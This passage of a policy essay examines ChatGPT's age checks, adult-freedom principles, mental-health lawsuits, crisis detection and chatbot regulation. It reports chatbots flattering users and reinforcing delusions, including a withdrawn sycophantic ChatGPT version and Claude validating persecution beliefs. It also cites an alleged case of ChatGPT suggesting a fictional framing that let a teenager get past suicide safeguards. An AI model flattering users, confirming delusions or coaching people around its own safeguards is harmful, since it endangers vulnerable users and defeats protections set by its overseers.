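This is better than keeping copies indefinitely, but it does not remove the objection. For up to a week, an outside company holds a document that identifies someone by name, and users have to trust that it then deletes the file. A shop assistant checking a customer's age usually just glances at the card and hands it back. Even a well-meaning company can be hacked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside supplier (not Persona) that had used them to review disputes about age. An adult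 who could lose his job or marriage if his sexual interests became known might reasonably refuse to upload his passport, even if the risk is small.

Age prediction also reduces the privacy of people who never asked for anything restricted. OpenAI analyses when they use ChatGPT and what they generally talk about. They can email an objection, or they can verify their age, after which the company stops predicting it. An adult who dislikes both prediction and verification has to choose one, and verification involves letting Persona analyse their face. For most people, prediction is probably less intrusive, because OpenAI already stores their conversations.

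### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that local law in some places requires users, including adults, to verify their age before they can continue using ChatGPT. Users in Italy verify through Persona, with a selfie, a document or both.

The US Supreme Court upheld one such law, by six votes to three, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Texas law makes commercial websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority held that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally and so did not have to pass the strictest constitutional test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the strictest test should apply, because adults have a right to see this material and the law makes them identify themselves first. The law probably does not cover ChatGPT, since erotica would be a tiny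 part of what it writes. But the ruling makes it harder for adults to argue in court that having to prove their age violates their rights.

Congress has considered going further. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from the office of lead sponsor Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the bill would also require all chatbots to verify users' ages. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with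 AI*.

The full Senate does not seem to have voted on the bill. The House passed its own package of online safety measures for children in June, but PYMNTS described its future as unclear in *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* that a Senate committee advanced four competing proposals in August, some about chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

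Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes this approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media bills and prefers better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls have gaps too. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could unlink their accounts from their parents' at any time and escape quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device.

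Ambrose has a stronger case about laws that cover every chatbot. Requiring proof of age for all of ChatGPT, rather than just for erotica, would make adults show a face or a passport even to ask for a recipe. Such a law would catch many of the minors whom age prediction misses, but it would subject every adult to the loss of privacy that OpenAI's system now imposes mainly on those it misclassifies.

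## Adults in mental-health crisis: the evidence, the lawsuits and the rules

Many of the people ChatGPT has reportedly harmed are adults, so even a perfect age check would not protect them. In 2026 a California court combined 12 lawsuits against OpenAI into one proceeding. The motion behind that order discussed eight of them, and only two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight were about the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

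### Altman's claim and Adler's reply

In October 2025, Altman claimed that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems with ChatGPT. Steven Adler, who once led the company's product safety team, doubted this and asked for proof in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*.

In 2021 Adler's team at OpenAI discovered that a text game running on the company's models was producing sexual fantasies, some of them about children or violent abduction, and that the model sometimes started them. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses. Adler recalls that the team worried less about erotica itself than about how strongly users became attached to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental-health problems. The Expert Council gave a similar warning almost five years later.

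Adler wanted OpenAI to show that the risks had fallen and to report on them regularly, perhaps every quarter, but he did not ask for a permanent ban. He had reason to doubt the company's word. In spring 2025 it had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and it later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Adler estimated that such a test would cost less than $10 in computing power.

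A supporter of adult freedom should want these reports too. Adults can judge a risk for themselves only if they know roughly how large it is, and OpenAI has most of the data.

### OpenAI's figures

On 27 October 2025, about two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI published its first estimates of the share of users who showed signs of trouble in a given week. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates and compares an updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with earlier models on deliberately difficult conversations. The table converts the shares into numbers of people by assuming 800 million weekly users, the figure used in press estimates such as the 560,000 in City AM's *ChatGPT*.

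| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard, rated by software (August GPT-5, then the update) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

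The groups overlap, so the rows cannot be added up. The groups also include teenagers. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

These figures support Altman's claim that the problem had been mitigated, in the limited sense that it had lessened. OpenAI estimated that the update had cut unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% to 80%, but the company was grading its own product against its own standard. In difficult conversations, clinicians found that the updated model still gave about 50% to 60% as many undesired answers as GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a careful company cannot be sure what the right answer is.

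OpenAI had compared its models' answers over time, but Adler complained that it had not said whether the share of users in distress was rising or falling. The figures are therefore evidence that ChatGPT was responding better, but not necessarily that its users were safer.

They also cannot show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. With 800 million users, ChatGPT would receive messages from many such people even if it never harmed anyone, and it might help some of them.

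### Whether chatbots cause the harm

An experiment can provide stronger evidence about causes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports one that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults, who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

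The participants who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But they chose how much to use it, so this finding does not show whether heavy use led to these problems or followed from them. Only the voice and the type of conversation were randomly assigned, and their effects were small and mixed. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without it. Four weeks is a short time for dependence to form, and a trial of this size is unlikely to include many people on the edge of psychosis.

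In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and two universities analysed a much larger set of conversations, 1.5 million, though with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. In some, Claude validated a user's belief that he was being persecuted. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

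That study is observational too, and it measures the potential for harm without tracking what happened to users afterwards. Still, the ratings are a problem for the adult-freedom principle because they weaken the idea that users' own approval will reveal which features are harmful. OpenAI cannot assume that a conversation is good for an adult because he enjoyed it, and somebody whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed may be especially satisfied. The severe cases were rare, so this doesn't justify restricting everyone.

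### The Raine case and the fictional frame

The best-known lawsuit concerns 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT went from helping him to acting as his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They say OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, since it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Their claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

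The parents also allege that Adam got past the safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story, and that ChatGPT had suggested this by offering to discuss suicide for writing or world-building. OpenAI denied causing his death. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

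If the allegation is true, the weakness in Altman's story-writing example is not just hypothetical, and his stricter rule for teenagers does not fix it for adults.

OpenAI has a partial solution that does not depend on knowing who is asking. ChatGPT can refuse to give anyone practical instructions for suicide, as OpenAI says it trains the model to do, and still help a novelist write about the characters and their grief. The novelist loses very little, because a story about suicide rarely needs a workable method. But this rule does not address the other half of the parents' complaint, that ChatGPT had become their son's confidant.

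### Lawsuits about adults

According to police, 56-year-old Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Soelberg's own estate brought a case in federal court.

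OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because it was too similar to the one in state court. He refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state proceedings would settle the matter, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

If the allegations are right, this is a hard case even for a strict follower of Mill. Mill's rule would have allowed OpenAI to step in, because Adams had not chosen to take any risk with a chatbot, but the company would have had to recognise the danger in time.

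In July 2026, a Californian with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Because he survived, a court may more easily learn what he understood and wanted at the time.

OpenAI publicly asked people to reserve judgment in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is a fair request, since a complaint presents one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages. The company has been blunter in court. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

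The California proceeding has grown quickly. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that about two dozen suits had been filed and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

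### Finding adults in distress

OpenAI tries to recognise distress from what people write. In September 2025 it began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it considered better at applying safety guidelines (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). ChatGPT also refers people to crisis lines and suggests breaks during long sessions.

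Attempts to detect a crisis can miss real ones and flag false ones. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its software had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that its protections needed to be more reliable in long conversations. By October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations. It has since worked on "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT notice a risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI calls this a difficult, long-term challenge because the signs can be subtle and scattered through ordinary messages.

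To detect crises better, OpenAI has to examine everyone's conversations, though the vast majority of users are well. Because crises are rare, many of the alarms will be false. Suppose software catches 90% of the 1.2 million weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else (both rates are assumptions). It would flag about 1.1 million people who may be in danger and 8 million others, so almost nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease.

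The harm from a false alarm depends on how OpenAI responds. If ChatGPT adds a crisis number to its answer, a novelist can ignore it, and 8 million such mistakes may be worth making. If ChatGPT refuses to continue his story, he loses the freedom Altman promised him. If OpenAI calls the police, the mistake could be traumatic. A sensible policy would therefore let ChatGPT offer help on weak evidence, but require much stronger evidence before restricting an adult or telling anyone else.

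*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest measure, an optional feature launched in May. An adult user nominates another adult, who must agree to the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in, with none of the chat included. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect what the user is going through.

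Letting adults decide while they are well who should be told if they become unwell is probably the best answer yet to the charge of paternalism, because OpenAI doesn't have to guess what they would want. But they can remove the contact at any time, even in the middle of a crisis.

The feature helps only people who sign up and have someone to nominate, which may exclude the loneliest users. Its alerts are for self-harm, so they would not cover a man whose delusions made him dangerous to his mother. Someone with paranoid beliefs about his family is also unlikely to nominate a relative.

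### Limits that apply to every adult

Under limits OpenAI adopted in October 2026, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if the information is available elsewhere online. It will not reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker got his weapons or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask about the effects on victims and about warning signs.

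A separate rule against giving practical information on weapons and security systems applies only to teenagers. For users of any age, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat that suggests a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

Lawsuits over violence were probably part of the reason for the October limits. In April 2026, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public. The day before the suits were filed, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or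 political talk of violence from dangerous talk. The October limits rely less on that ability because the user's reason no longer matters.

The suits also show how monitoring can create legal risk. OpenAI can argue that it could not have known about a danger it never detected, but that defence is much harder to make once its own software has flagged an account. This gives a company reason to report more people or restrict a whole subject.

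The new limits are compatible with the adult-freedom principle, since they aim to protect other people. But they also withhold detail that a criminologist or a journalist could use legitimately, and that a determined attacker can find with a search engine. The case for the limits is strongest if ChatGPT's patient, personalised answers feed an obsession in a way that scattered web pages do not. That is plausible, and OpenAI could test it and include the results in the violence-prevention report it has promised for early 2027.

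### What lawmakers and regulators have done

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one chatbot bill and vetoed another on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica. The bill he signed, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and protects adults and minors. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, which plausibly includes ChatGPT. Operators must have and publish a procedure for handling suicidal users of any age, including referral to a crisis service. If a user could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not human. For users they know to be minors, operators must also provide break reminders and take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue.

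AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, would have protected only minors. It would have barred companies from offering them companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, sexual conversation or certain other harms. Newsom feared that a rule this broad could in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots at all. SB 243 requires much less. A company must have a plan for an adult in crisis, but the law lets the company decide most of what the plan contains.

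The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, also began with children. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured and limited the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

The FTC's 2026 investigation extends beyond minors. The agency has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). That headline suggests that AI agents acting outside their instructions are a large part of the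 agency's concern, so the investigation may do little for adults in distress.

State governments have come closer to addressing the question Adler raised. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states emphasise children but also accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide. The states cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

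In these suits, the states can win on their main claim by proving that OpenAI misled people about the risks, whatever the users' ages, so a court doesn't have to decide how much freedom an adult should have. A loss would give OpenAI a strong reason to publish the kind of evidence Adler wanted before it next announces that a danger is under control.
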